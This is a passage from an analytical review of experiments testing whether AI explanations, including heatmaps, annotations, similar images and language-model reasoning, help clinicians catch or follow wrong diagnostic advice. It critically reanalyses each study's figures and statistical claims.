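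This fits the cost-benefit account well, although the departments differed in too many ways for the fieldwork to isolate a cause. The fieldwork also doesn't show that the lung radiologists made better decisions, because Lebovitz and colleagues did not have the patients' long-term outcomes. Ignoring the AI may sometimes have led to unnecessary callbacks. One radiologist called a woman back because of an area that the AI had not marked, and a colleague who saw the new images judged it benign.

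Stated reasons might have helped the bone-age department most. Its radiologists give more weight to the fingers than to the wrist, and one said they might disagree with the AI if it relied on wrist bones. A heatmap could have shown them whether it did, and was technically available for the algorithm, but the hospital had not installed it. Lebovitz and colleagues expect explanations to make it easier to probe the AI's results, but not to ensure that clinicians have the time or the will to do so.

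### Where clinicians look when the advice is wrong

Eye-tracking can record whether clinicians look at an explanation, but not how they interpret it. Nagendran, Festor and colleagues used it in a simulated intensive care ward in *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour* (2024). Each physician assessed six patients with sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. The patients were mannequins with a vital-signs monitor and a paper chart. For each patient, the physician chose doses of intravenous fluid and of a drug that raises blood pressure, saw the AI's recommended doses, and could then change the prescription.

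The researchers chose the six recommended doses and made two of them dangerously high or low. Four explanations appeared beside each recommendation: how much better the recommended dose was than the alternatives, its predicted effect on the patient's risk of death, the five most important features, and the three most influential past cases.

The 19 physicians with usable eye-tracking data fixated on the AI screen an average of 962 times when the advice was unsafe and 704 times when it was safe. Nearly all of the extra attention went to the recommendation. Physicians fixated on each explanation about 94 times with unsafe advice and 75 times with safe advice, a difference that was not statistically significant. Nagendran and colleagues acknowledge that they had too few participants to detect a difference, so the result is weak evidence that physicians pay no extra attention to explanations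 when advice is unsafe.

*Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* (Festor, Nagendran and colleagues, 2025), a companion paper, gives the decisions of all 38 physicians. The researchers asked the physicians whether they would stop the AI's recommendation if a machine were about to carry it out. They would have stopped 83% of the unsafe recommendations and 29% of the safe ones, letting about 13 of the 76 unsafe recommendations go ahead. In roughly seven of those 13 cases, they asked for a second opinion, usually from a senior colleague. The paper counts these requests as rejections in its headline figure of 92% of unsafe recommendations rejected.

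The physicians looked back at the chart or the monitor no more after unsafe advice than after safe advice. They had already chosen a dose, and the unsafe recommendations were extreme, so comparing the two may often have been enough to expose the error.

The explanations could hardly have helped physicians spot the unsafe advice, because safe and unsafe advice for the same patient came with identical explanations. No group saw the advice without explanations, so the experiment can't show whether explanations made physicians more or less likely to stop unsafe advice. The physicians' ratings of how useful each explanation was did not correlate with how much they had looked at it, which is another reason to distrust self-reports.

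In *Eye-Tracking Evidence That Verifiable Explanations Support Visual Evidence Checking* (2026), Han, Ouyang and colleagues tested AI explanations designed to be checked against the image. Fifty-six medical students and doctors judged whether each of 24 chest X-rays showed fluid around the lung. The AI's answer was wrong for six of the X-rays. Half of the participants could open a card that described where to look and what to look for, such as a blunted corner where the diaphragm meets the ribs. The card did not include a diagnosis.

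| When the AI was wrong | No card | Card available |
|---|---|---|
| Eye movements between the AI's answer and the X-ray | 6.0 | 8.5 |
| Time spent looking at the X-ray | 4.3 seconds | 5.1 seconds |
| Accepted the AI's answer with no recorded check | 37.5% | 31.0% |
| Rejected the AI's answer | 51.2% | 56.5% |

The card clearly made people look at the X-ray more. The third row is less convincing, because opening the card counted as a check. The difference in the last row is about nine decisions out of 168, and Han and colleagues do not treat it as evidence that the card improved diagnosis. With only two possible answers, random guessing would have rejected half of the wrong advice. The card could direct people to the right corner of the lung, but they still had to judge whether that corner was blunted.

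*Eye tracking as a tool to quantify the effects of CAD display*, a pilot study of chest X-rays with simulated AI boxes, suggests that readers who check quickly might accept more false boxes. When a box correctly marked a nodule, the three radiologists found it 1.3 seconds sooner than without the box and looked at it for 1.3 seconds longer. One radiologist took a median of about 5 seconds over these X-rays, while the other two took 13 to 15. On 12 normal X-rays with a false box, the fastest reader accepted eight of the boxes and the others accepted one each. Speed may not fully explain this, since the fastest reader also made more mistakes on the same 12 X-rays without the boxes.

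## Experiments with heatmaps, annotations and example images

To learn whether a visual explanation helps clinicians catch errors, researchers need to show the same wrong advice with and without the explanation. Few have done this with clinicians, and the results conflict. In Milan, breast radiologists followed wrong advice about half as often when they could see heatmaps. In the United States, heatmaps did not help hospital clinicians correct for a biased model's advice, even though they highlighted parts of the X-ray unrelated to the disease.

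### Heatmaps beside deliberately wrong categories

Pesapane, Latronico and colleagues describe the Milan experiment in *Evaluating Cognitive Biases in AI-Assisted Mammography Interpretation* (2026). Between March and June 2024, the six radiologists read the 200 mammograms first without AI, then with AI categories, and finally with both the categories and Grad-CAM heatmaps. The investigators had shifted the AI category by one step on 60 of the mammograms. On half of those 60, the radiologists saw the category before they decided, and on the other half they decided first and could then revise their answer.

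That makes 180 decisions of each kind in each session with AI. AuntMinnieEurope gives these results:

| Response to a wrong category | Category only | Category and heatmap |
|---|---|---|
| Followed it after seeing it first | 65 of 180 (36.1%) | 32 of 180 (17.8%) |
| Gave up a correct first answer for it | 61 of 180 (33.9%) | 31 of 180 (17.2%) |

The percentages in the second row are out of all 180 decisions, including those in which the radiologist's first answer was already wrong. The rate at which radiologists abandoned correct answers would be somewhat higher if it counted only the decisions in which their first answer was correct.

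The two least experienced radiologists gained most from the heatmaps. When they saw the advice first, they followed 41.7% of the wrong categories without heatmaps and 20.0% with them. For the two most experienced, the rate fell from 30.0% to roughly one in six. With only two people in each group, one unusually cautious or trusting radiologist could account for much of the difference.

The effect is also clearly smaller after statistical adjustment. In the adjusted model, heatmaps multiplied the odds of following wrong advice by 0.56. This would lower a rate of 36.1% to about 24%, a reduction of a third instead of the half seen in the raw figures. The conversion is rough because the model estimates odds for individual readers and cases.

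All six radiologists saw the heatmaps in the last session, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of the heatmaps from the effect of practice. By then they had read every mammogram twice and spent a whole session with an AI that was often wrong, so they may well have noticed that it was unreliable. The gap between sessions would make them forget individual mammograms, but not that general impression. Showing half of the radiologists the heatmaps in the second session and the bare categories in the third would have made it possible to tell the two effects apart.

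There is some evidence that the radiologists did not simply distrust the AI. If they had ignored it, they would have lost its help on the other 140 mammograms, but their accuracy on these was 90.1% with categories and heatmaps, compared with 86.2% when they read alone. AuntMinnieEurope does not give their accuracy with categories alone, so heatmaps may also have made them reject some correct advice.

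The heatmaps may also have revealed some of the planted errors, since AuntMinnieEurope does not mention that they were changed to match the shifted categories. Suppose the network found nothing on a mammogram and graded it 1, and the investigators raised this to 2, a benign finding. A faint heatmap with no clear centre would then suggest that there was no finding. The heatmap would be a weaker clue if they lowered a 4 to a 3, because it would mark the mass either way.

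The investigators could have reduced this problem by using Grad-CAM to make heatmaps for the substituted category, since Grad-CAM works for any category that the network scores. The order of the sessions and the possible mismatch would both exaggerate the benefit of heatmaps. The Milan result is therefore weak evidence about how radiologists would handle a network's own errors, which are less likely to contradict the heatmap.

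### Heatmaps that pointed to irrelevant evidence

Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) ran a better test in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, using a model that was wrong for a bad reason and a heatmap that showed the reason. According to AHRQ PSNet's summary, they recruited 457 physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants who worked in hospitals in 13 American states. The clinicians read short descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, looked at their chest X-rays, and judged whether the cause was pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. Without AI, their judgments were correct about 73% of the time.

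The researchers then added the AI's predictions, and half of the clinicians also saw heatmaps. Each series included three cases with predictions from a deliberately biased model. One such model gave a high probability of pneumonia to patients aged 80 or over. According to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, the researchers had trained a network to predict age and presented its output as a prediction of pneumonia. Its heatmaps therefore highlighted signs of age, such as low bone density, instead of the lungs.

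A standard model raised the clinicians' accuracy by 2.9 percentage points without heatmaps and by 4.4 points with them. Biased models lowered it by 11.3 points, to about 62%, and the heatmaps did not help clinicians recover from this decline.

This result is troubling because the heatmaps accurately showed that the model was relying on bones when it was supposed to be detecting pneumonia. A radiologist who investigates shortcut learning would probably recognise the problem immediately. But the clinicians in the experiment had to recognise it while making a diagnosis, and Jabbour points out that they also had to understand what the heatmaps showed.

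The clinicians might have had a sensible reason to ignore the misplaced colour. Heatmaps often miss the lesion even when the model is right, so a clinician who has seen a few may take a highlighted collarbone as a fault in the heatmap rather than in the diagnosis. Pneumonia is also a plausible diagnosis for an 80-year-old with respiratory failure, so the prediction itself would not have looked strange.

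The University of Michigan experiment undermines the assumption that clinicians will reject advice once an explanation reveals an irrelevant reason for it. The university's conclusion that clinicians cannot catch bad advice even with an explanation is too strong, because many of their answers were still correct. An explanation that pointed to a printed letter might have alarmed them more, but many real shortcuts involve ordinary parts of the body.

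### Boxes, typical cases and similar images

Between April and September 2022, 220 American physicians took part in an online experiment that compared two kinds of explanation for the same AI advice. A local explanation was a box around the region of the chest X-ray that supposedly supported the diagnosis. A global explanation was a typical X-ray of the suggested diagnosis, shown beside the patient's own with a note that the AI had found the two similar. The participants were 132 radiologists and 88 physicians in internal or emergency medicine, and three-quarters of the whole group were residents.

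The experiment reused the eight X-rays and the advice from *Do as AI say*, the earlier test of whether physicians defer to AI more than to colleagues. Each physician received correct advice on six X-rays and incorrect advice on two. For each X-ray, they examined the image, saw the advice, and accepted, edited or rejected it. Three radiologists prepared all the boxes and chose all the typical images, so the explanations for incorrect advice were as polished as those for correct advice.

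| Advice | Correct diagnoses with boxes | Correct diagnoses with typical images |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 541 of 583 (92.8%) | 617 of 723 (85.3%) |
| Wrong | 45 of 191 (23.6%) | 62 of 238 (26.1%) |

Boxes clearly helped physicians when the advice was right. When it was wrong, the difference of 2.5 points was not statistically significant (P = 0.39). A rough 95% confidence interval from the raw counts runs from about 11 points worse with boxes to 6 points better. Accounting for each physician judging more than one case would widen it. The experiment therefore cannot rule out that boxes make errors considerably harder to catch.

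In terms of the accuracy formula, with p as the share of right advice, overall accuracy is:

With boxes: A = 0.928p + 0.236(1 − p)

With typical images: A = 0.853p + 0.261(1 − p)

If p is the share of advice that is right, boxes improve overall accuracy when 0.075p is greater than 0.025(1 − p), which means when p is above 25%. Any AI a hospital would consider buying is right more often than that. Even if the true loss on wrong advice were 11 points, boxes would still improve overall accuracy once about 59% of the advice was right. Boxes would therefore look better in an evaluation of overall accuracy almost regardless of how they affected physicians' ability to catch errors.

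After wrong advice, physicians reached the wrong diagnosis about three-quarters of the time with either explanation. No group saw the advice without an explanation, so the experiment can't show whether the explanations helped or hurt.

Boxes may help physicians find abnormalities that are hard to locate. When the AI correctly diagnosed a broken rib, 64% of physicians with boxes agreed, compared with 46% of those with typical images. A box shows where to look among the many ribs, while a picture of another patient's fracture does not. But boxes may also lead physicians to see disease that is not there. On a normal X-ray that the AI labelled as pneumonia, 6 of 28 physicians with boxes gave the right diagnosis, compared with 11 of 28 with typical images. With so few physicians, this difference could be due to chance.

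Physicians also agreed with the advice more quickly when it came with a box. The investigators measured "simple trust", which combines how closely a physician's final diagnosis matches the advice with how quickly the physician reaches it. Boxes raised simple trust whether the advice was right or wrong, which the investigators interpret as reliance without verification. Response times alone can't show this, because a box is quicker to check than a second X-ray. Physicians spent about 19 seconds considering advice with boxes and 23 seconds considering advice with typical images, and some of that difference may reflect easier verification rather than less verification.

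The physicians' ratings of the advice's usefulness and their confidence in their diagnoses did not differ significantly between the two explanations.

A comparison with unexplained advice comes from dermatology. Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, asked 623 lay people whether photographs showed melanoma or a harmless mole. Each participant saw 12 photographs, and the AI was right about 10 of them. Some participants saw only the AI's answer and its confidence. Others also received a Grad-CAM heatmap, a set of similar images or a written explanation from a language model. The AI changed accuracy by the following numbers of percentage points in the groups without written explanations:

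| Advice | Answer only | With heatmap | With similar images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | +8.6 | +9.5 | +10.9 |
| Wrong | −14.6 | −15.3 | −17.0 |

Both pictures seem to have made the advice slightly more persuasive, whether it was right or wrong. The differences were small, and Xu and colleagues found no significant difference in overall accuracy between the types of explanation.

The similar images could hardly have exposed an error, because the software chose only images with the same label as its prediction. If it mistook a harmless mole for a melanoma, every picture beside the mole showed a melanoma. The closest matches regardless of diagnosis might have included some harmless moles, which would have given the participant a reason to doubt the prediction. The typical images in the chest X-ray experiment had the same weakness, since they always illustrated the AI's suggested diagnosis.

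Xu and colleagues also tested 153 primary care physicians on a harder task, naming the skin disease themselves. The AI raised the share of correct first diagnoses from 11.5% to about 33%. Wrong advice had almost no effect on accuracy, with or without an explanation. Xu and colleagues conclude that the physicians were resilient to the AI's errors.

Xu and colleagues' conclusion is hard to accept because the physicians started out right only 11.5% of the time, which left them few correct answers to lose. Each saw only two or three wrong predictions, so at that rate all 153 together would have had about 44 correct answers to lose, or 11 for each type of explanation. A physician who replaced a wrong diagnosis with the AI's different wrong diagnosis would also have followed bad advice without any change in accuracy. Xu and colleagues support their conclusion with results from medical students,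 who relied on the AI more than the physicians did. Those results suggest that training offers some protection, but they don't show whether heatmaps or similar images helped the physicians catch errors.

### Annotations that help clinicians accept correct advice

Visual explanations help most clearly when the AI's advice is right. Gaube, Jussupow and colleagues (2024), in *Underreliance Harms Human-AI Collaboration More Than Overreliance in Medical Imaging*, tested an AI that detects bleeding inside the skull by having 125 clinicians from ten countries read 50 head CT scans. Each clinician read every scan in three separate sessions, once without AI, once with the AI's prediction alone, and once with the prediction and annotations on the scan. Unlike the Milan team, Gaube's team randomised the order.

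The trial, published in *The Lancet Digital Health* in 2026, included 50 radiologists and 75 novices, with other physicians and trainees among the novices (Yesil, 2026, *Explainable AI Improves Diagnostic Accuracy in Brain Scans*). The AI was right on 80% of the scans. On those scans, annotated advice multiplied the odds of a correct diagnosis by 1.84 compared with no AI. This would raise the accuracy of a clinician who got 80% of them right without AI to about 88%.

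This figure includes the effect of the prediction alone, so it overstates what the annotations added. But according to the preprint's abstract, annotated advice reduced under-reliance and improved performance, particularly on difficult scans with a bleed. A marked bleed is quick to check, and some radiologists in Del Gaizo's survey had asked for this kind of marking.

As the preprint's title indicates, rejecting correct advice did more harm in this trial than following wrong advice. The mix of cases explains at least some of this. Each clinician received right advice on 40 scans and wrong advice on 10. Suppose a clinician rejects 10% of the right advice and follows 30% of the wrong advice. That produces four errors from under-reliance and three from over-reliance, although each piece of wrong advice is three times as likely to lead to an error. The trial's conclusion is about the total number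 of errors, so it is compatible with strong automation bias.

With correct annotated advice, clinicians read each scan about 1.8 seconds faster than without AI, but this difference could be due to chance. Clinicians, especially novices, rated annotated advice as more useful than bare predictions.

An earlier experiment from Susanne Gaube's group also found that annotations help people with less expertise accept correct advice. In *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays* (2023), some of the AI advice came with marks that showed where on the X-ray the condition was. The marks significantly improved the accuracy of internal and emergency medicine physicians. Radiologists improved only slightly, and not significantly, according to AuntMinnieEurope's *AI advice on x-rays improves interpretation among nonexperts*. All the advice was correct,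 so the experiment did not test whether the marks do harm when the AI is wrong.

Much of the benefit of heatmaps can come from something other than helping radiologists reject wrong advice, even when that appears to be the cause. Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable AI improves task performance in human–AI collaboration*, randomly assigned radiologists to see an AI score alone or the same score with a heatmap. The radiologists looked for lung lesions on 50 chest X-rays, seven of which showed one. Balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity and specificity, was 83.8% with heatmaps and 79.1% without them. The radiologists knew that the AI could make mistakes but not how often.

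Senoner and colleagues had predicted that heatmaps would make radiologists more likely both to follow right advice and to overrule wrong advice. Their overall figures allow a partial check. Radiologists found the same share of lesions with and without heatmaps, so the 4.7-point gain in balanced accuracy must have come from the 43 X-rays without a lesion. This required specificity to rise by about 9.4 points, equivalent to four of those X-rays. But the AI's accuracy implies that it raised false alarms on only three. Even if the heatmaps had led every radiologist to reject all three, some of the gain would still have come from X-rays that the AI had correctly cleared.

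The heatmaps may well have helped in two ways. A heatmap over a normal blood vessel might help a radiologist dismiss a false alarm from the AI, and one without any suspicious spot might reassure a radiologist who was about to raise a false alarm of their own. Balanced accuracy counts both equally. It also doesn't show what happened on the two X-rays where the AI missed a lesion, which are the errors that matter most to patients.

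Other experiments have found that adding a heatmap to the AI's prediction barely helps clinicians. The systematic review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes one in which 35 neurosurgeons each read 25 brain MRI scans. They were 82.5% accurate alone, 87.7% with the AI's prediction and 88.5% with the prediction and a heatmap. The gain from adding the heatmap was not statistically significant.

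Average results can hide differences between clinicians. In an experiment with another medical imaging model, some clinicians performed worse with explanations than without them. Explanations made participants more confident but had no significant effect on how much they trusted the model or relied on it. A hospital that bought the system because of its average effect could therefore make some of its clinicians less accurate, and they would probably not notice.

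### Why the experiments disagree

An explanation can expose an error only if it looks different when the advice is wrong. The experiments varied greatly in this respect:

| Experiment | Source of the errors | What the picture could reveal | Effect on wrong advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mammograms in Milan | Investigators shifted the category | Perhaps a mismatch with the category | Radiologists followed it about half as often |
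| Respiratory failure | The model detected age, not disease | Colour on irrelevant parts of the body | Clinicians did not recover their accuracy |
| Chest X-rays with boxes or typical images | Radiologists wrote plausible wrong advice | Only what a radiologist could read from the image | No reliable difference between the displays |
| Melanoma, lay participants | The model's own mistakes | Heatmap: where the model looked; similar images: almost nothing | Slightly larger losses than with the answer alone |

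The simulated intensive care ward was an extreme case, since Nagendran and colleagues had inadvertently shown identical explanations with safe and unsafe doses.

In an experiment that rated explanations separately from the AI's advice, correct explanations misled people into agreeing with wrong advice, and explanations with many mistakes reduced performance when the advice was right. To help clinicians catch errors, explanations would need to become visibly worse when the model is about to be wrong, which current methods do not guarantee.

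This condition can be made more precise. Let w be the share of wrong advice that comes with an odd-looking explanation, and r the share of right advice that does. Suppose a clinician who would otherwise follow all the advice rejects it whenever the explanation looks odd, and then always finds the right answer to cases with wrong advice but never to cases with right advice. The habit improves overall accuracy only if

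w ÷ r > p ÷ (1 − p)

In the Milan study, where 70% of the advice was right, an odd explanation would mean the advice was probably wrong only if odd explanations were more than 2.3 times as common with wrong advice as with right advice. With an AI that is right 95% of the time, they would have to be more than 19 times as common. The same heatmaps could therefore improve accuracy in an experiment with many planted errors and reduce it in a clinic.

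Real clinicians can do better than automatic rejection by looking at the scan again, which takes time but need not reduce accuracy. Whether they do so presumably depends on their expertise and workload. The Milan radiologists were reading the kind of image they specialise in, while the clinicians in the respiratory failure experiment did more general hospital work, which may explain some of the contrast between the two experiments. But expertise can't be the whole explanation, because the least experienced radiologists in Milan appeared to gain the most.

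Researchers also disagree about what should count as an AI explanation. In *The impact of AI suggestions on radiologists' decisions*, a pilot study with mammograms, a senior radiologist drew the heatmaps, and participants saw them only if they clicked a button. Such heatmaps show what a human expert considers suspicious, so they are likely to be tidier than Grad-CAM output. If few participants click the button, a small average effect may mean either that heatmaps do not help or that most people did not look at them.

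Cropping an image can remove the errors that a heatmap is best at revealing. *Algorithmic transparency and interpretability measures improve radiologists' performance in BI-RADS 4 classification* used 200 mammograms, each with one suspicious mass and cropped to a box around it. The heatmaps coloured the pixels according to their contribution to the AI's prediction. They might show which part of the mass influenced the AI, but they could not show that it had relied on a label or on healthy tissue elsewhere in the breast, because these had been cropped out.

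Different displays may suit different errors. *Examining explainable artificial intelligence in TNM staging with PET-CT* reports interviews with radiologists about AI that stages cancer, or grades how far it has spread. One display let them check individual lesions and notice when the AI had misjudged one, but it did not show how the AI combined the lesions into a stage. A more abstract display exposed some errors in the overall decision, but the radiologists found it hard to interpret and not very useful. They trusted a third display most because it resembled their own reasoning. The interviews did not measure how many errors the radiologists would catch, and the third display did not necessarily expose the most.

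The comparison group matters as much as the display. The 1.84-fold increase in the haemorrhage trial came from comparing annotated advice with no AI. The chest X-ray experiment compared two explanations with each other, and the Milan experiment compared heatmaps with an earlier session. To isolate the explanation's effect, a study must compare the same advice with and without the explanation, in random order.

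The haemorrhage trial has such a comparison. Its 125 participants each saw 10 scans with wrong advice in each AI session, giving about 1,250 decisions with annotations and 1,250 without, compared with 180 of each kind in Milan. According to the abstract, annotations reduced under-reliance, but no reduction in over-reliance is mentioned. Gaube and colleagues call for measures that go beyond current explanation methods.

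## Experiments with written reasoning from language models

Unlike a heatmap, a written explanation can state how a model interpreted a mass, which gives the radiologist something specific to check. A chain-of-thought explanation, in which a language model writes out its reasoning step by step, contains many such statements. It should therefore offer more chances to catch an error, but it can also make a wrong answer more convincing.

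### Radiologists with step-by-step reasoning

The best result for written reasoning comes from *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026). The researchers gave 101 American radiologists 20 cases each from the image quiz of the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Each case had a description of about 55 words and one or two CT or MRI images, and the radiologists typed in a diagnosis. Some worked alone. The others received one of three kinds of advice from GPT-4, chosen at random: a short answer, a ranked list of five diagnoses with a comment on each, or a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning. The researchers left the model's mistakes in the advice.

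One patient was a 59-year-old woman who had been blind in her right eye for years. She had a mass in that eye socket and many more in her liver. The correct diagnosis was melanoma of the eye, which the step-by-step answer gave. The ranked list put metastatic carcinoma first and did not include melanoma.

Radiologists given step-by-step reasoning were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those working alone. The gain was 5.0 points with the short answer and 2.5 with the ranked list, and either gain could be due to chance. Accuracy was 7.2 points higher with step-by-step reasoning than with the short answer (95% confidence interval 0.3 to 14.2).

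Spitzer and colleagues conclude that the reasoning helped radiologists identify and correct the model's errors. Their own figures on how often radiologists followed the advice make this doubtful:

| Advice | Model's diagnosis was right | Radiologists followed a right diagnosis | Radiologists followed a wrong diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short answer | 15 of 20 cases | 88.9% | 28.3% |
| Ranked list (first diagnosis) | 13 of 20 cases | 75–88% | 63–80% |
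| Step-by-step reasoning | 16 of 20 cases | 92.4% | 30.4% |

(Spitzer and colleagues report separate rates for correct and incorrect explanations. The single figures pool them, using the numbers of cases that the published percentages imply.)

Radiologists followed the model's wrong diagnoses about equally often whether they saw its reasoning or a short answer. In the reasoning group, 73.9% of all answers were correct diagnoses that matched the model's, compared with 66.7% in the short-answer group. This 7.2-point gap accounts for the whole difference in accuracy. Roughly 4.5 points arose because the model was right on one more case when it had to reason, and the other 2.7 because radiologists followed its correct diagnoses slightly more often.

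The reasoning group may still have done somewhat better on the cases with wrong advice, because its members averaged about as many right answers on four such cases as the short-answer group did on five. But the cases differed between the groups, so the difference in results may have nothing to do with the reasoning.

Another result suggests that radiologists did not check the reasoning carefully. They followed a correct diagnosis 94.0% of the time when the step-by-step reasoning contained mistakes, compared with 90.8% when the reasoning was correct. Radiologists who were checking each step would presumably have hesitated more over the flawed reasoning.

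Spitzer and colleagues tried to allow for differences in the model's accuracy. In a statistical model that adjusted for whether the diagnosis and explanation were correct, radiologists still did better with reasoning than with the short answer. The researchers then looked only at cases where all three formats were equally right or equally wrong. Radiologists scored 94.0% with reasoning, 95.8% with the list, 89.6% with the short answer and 77.6% alone, and reasoning had no significant effect. The researchers note that this analysis excludes the cases in which the advice made the most difference. The high scores with advice also suggest that the model was right on nearly all of the remaining cases, so the comparison provides almost no evidence about catching errors.

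The short answer also usually included a brief rationale, so the experiment compares a long explanation with a short one rather than with unexplained advice. The short answer averaged 63 words and the step-by-step version 189. Adjusting for the length of the advice, the time radiologists took and the length of their answers reduced the step-by-step version's lead over the short answer to 2.5 points. That adjustment may be too severe, since length is part of what makes step-by-step reasoning different.

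Radiologists did worst with the ranked list, which is surprising because doctors are trained to consider several diagnoses. In three of the seven cases where the first diagnosis was wrong, the right one was second on the list, yet radiologists mostly went with the first. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that five named options seem complete, so readers stop looking for a sixth. The list's errors may also have been more believable. For example, metastatic carcinoma is a wrong but not far-fetched diagnosis for the woman with the eye tumour.

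GPT-4 alone was more accurate than any of the groups. A radiologist who copied every step-by-step diagnosis would have scored 80%. The radiologists could therefore have become more accurate by deferring more often, without checking anything.

### Written reasons for skin photographs

Written reasons strongly affected lay people, who have little medical training to check them against, both when the AI was right and when it was wrong. In their melanoma experiment, Xu and colleagues also gave some lay participants written reasons. When the AI was right, participants' accuracy rose by 13.4 points with a written reason and by 8.6 with the answer alone. When it was wrong, accuracy fell by 21.1 points with a written reason and by 14.6 with the answer alone.

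Written reasons still produced the larger overall gain, 7.7 points against 4.8, because the AI was usually right. On these figures, they would improve overall accuracy whenever the AI was right more than about 58% of the time, even though they made its errors considerably more harmful.

Xu and colleagues used an image classifier to make the diagnosis, then gave its answer to a separate model, GPT-4V, a version of GPT-4 that accepts images. They instructed GPT-4V to explain the reason for the diagnosis in short bullet points and did not invite it to disagree. The prompt also told it to list only criteria it was certain of and to say nothing else, which left it little room to express doubt. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that the prompt may have made the tone more confident.

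The explanations were rarely entirely made up. When the classifier mistook an unusual but harmless mole for melanoma, GPT-4V wrote that the mole's two halves did not match. Asymmetry is a real warning sign, and the mole did look a little irregular. But the reader could not tell that GPT-4V had looked for signs of melanoma because someone had told it to.

Zewe reports in *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, an MIT News article, that the experiment's primary care physicians did best when given only the prediction and its confidence score. Their accuracy rose by about 26 points in that condition and by 17.7 points with a written reason. But the confidence interval for the difference runs from about 21 points worse with the written reason to 4 points better, so the ranking could easily be due to chance.

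Wrong advice hardly changed the physicians' accuracy, but few of their answers were correct to begin with, so accuracy had little room to fall. With written reasons, physicians who were more confident also tended to be more accurate (a correlation of 0.49, compared with 0.08 without AI), and this improvement held when the AI was wrong. Physicians who feel less sure when they are wrong might ask for a biopsy or a colleague's opinion.

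Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* gives Xu's account of why training matters: an expert can check an explanation against what they already know, while a less experienced person may treat it as part of the evidence. The lay results fit this account well, but the physicians' data are too limited to confirm the part about experts.

Xu and colleagues also varied when participants saw the advice. Half decided first, then saw the advice and decided again. The other half saw the advice at once and later reconsidered with it hidden. Among both lay people and physicians, the two orders led to about the same accuracy on the second decision.

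The researchers nevertheless warn against showing the AI's answer first. They classed participants as deferential if they were right only when the AI was right. Showing the AI's answer first raised the share of deferential lay people by an average of 8.4 percentage points, which was not statistically significant. Among physicians who were given written reasons, it raised the share by 19.0 points.

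That last figure is weak evidence. The 153 physicians were split across eight conditions, with about 19 in each, so 19 points is three or four people. The definition is also a poor fit for such a hard task, because a physician who is right 11.5% of the time and sees two wrong predictions would get both cases wrong 78% of the time even if they ignored the AI.

### How a persuasive reason inflates belief in advice

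*When Medical AI Explanations Help and When They Harm* (Khanna, Wang and colleagues, 2025) measured how written reasons affected the beliefs of 257 medical students, who were in their fourth to sixth year at a hospital in Wuhan. Each student read 15 short cases, without images, and divided 100 percentage points among five drugs, then divided them again after seeing advice from GPT-4o. Better estimates earned more money. The AI was right on 73.4% of the questions in the test bank, and the students had scored 61.7% in an earlier test.

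Students were randomly assigned to see the advice with or without a paragraph of medical reasoning. The outcome was the probability that they ended up giving to the correct drug:

| | Without reasons | With reasons |
|---|---|---|
| AI right | 87.4% | 93.7% |
| AI wrong | 14.3% | 9.4% |

Averaged over all the cases, adding reasons to the AI's recommendations raised students' accuracy by 3.3 points. Reasons did the most harm when students had first chosen the correct drug and the AI then gave wrong advice. These students ended on the correct drug 35.7% of the time when they saw only the recommendation, and 21.3% of the time when it came with a reason. When students began with the wrong drug and the AI was right, reasons raised their accuracy by 13.9 points.

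Khanna and colleagues explain this with a version of Bayes' rule. Let μ be the AI's accuracy, and assume that when it is wrong it is equally likely to name any of the other four drugs. If a student gave the recommended drug a probability p beforehand, the probability afterwards is

p × μ × ψ ÷ [p × μ × ψ + (1 − p) × (1 − μ) ÷ 4]

The factor ψ (psi) is the extra weight that a persuasive reason adds. Khanna and colleagues write it as exp(λq), where q measures how good the reason seems, from 0 to 1, and λ measures how susceptible the person is to reasons. Without a reason, ψ is 1 and the formula reduces to ordinary Bayesian updating.

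Suppose a student gives 50% to drug A, 30% to drug B and 20% to the other three together. The AI, which is right 73% of the time, recommends B. Without a reason, the calculation for B is

(0.30 × 0.73) ÷ (0.30 × 0.73 + 0.70 × 0.0675) = 0.219 ÷ 0.266 = 82%

Now suppose the reason is persuasive enough to double the weight of the advice, so that ψ = 2:

0.438 ÷ (0.438 + 0.047) = 90%

| | Before the advice | After B, no reason | After B, persuasive reason |
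|---|---|---|---|
| Drug A | 50% | 13% | 7% |
| Drug B | 30% | 82% | 90% |
| Other three drugs | 20% | 5% | 3% |

The reason raises the probability of drug B from 82% to 90% and lowers that of drug A from 13% to 7%, so it helps if B is correct and hurts if A is correct. The doubling is only an illustration, but it gives changes of about the size that Khanna and colleagues observed.

Most of the harm in this example comes from the recommendation alone, which lowers drug A from 50% to 13%. A perfectly rational student should accept that drop, given the AI's record. The reason then cuts the remaining 13% by about half.

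The formula also runs backwards. From a student's estimates before and after the advice, Khanna and colleagues work out how accurate the student must have assumed the AI to be. With reasons, the average was 88.2% when the AI was right and 79.2% when it was wrong, against a true figure of 73%. The paper presents the excess of 15.2 points as a result of explained advice, but students who saw no reasons already had an excess of 10.9 points. Reasons added 4.3 points when the AI was right and 3.3 when it was wrong. (The paper's own illustration contains a slip. A student who moves from 30% to 85% has, by the formula, treated the AI as about 77% accurate, not 85%.)

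This result depends on the model's assumption that reasons for wrong advice are, on average, as convincing as reasons for right advice. If the student had found the reason for B unconvincing and halved the weight of the advice (ψ = 0.5), drug A would have kept about 22%, more than it kept after the bare recommendation. Written reasons can therefore help people catch errors if bad advice tends to come with reasons they can recognize as weak. Medical students reading text could not do this, at least with GPT-4o. Radiologists might do better because they have the scan in front of them, and a claim about a smooth margin is easier to check than one about cholesterol targets.

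Khanna and colleagues also tested AI advice that stated its uncertainty, for example "70% B, 30% A". Adding reasons to this advice lowered performance by 6.6 points when the AI was wrong, compared with 3.1 points when the AI gave a single recommendation. They conclude that stated uncertainty makes the harm worse. The standard errors they report are too large to support this conclusion, since the two losses differ by 3.5 points with a standard error of about 3.

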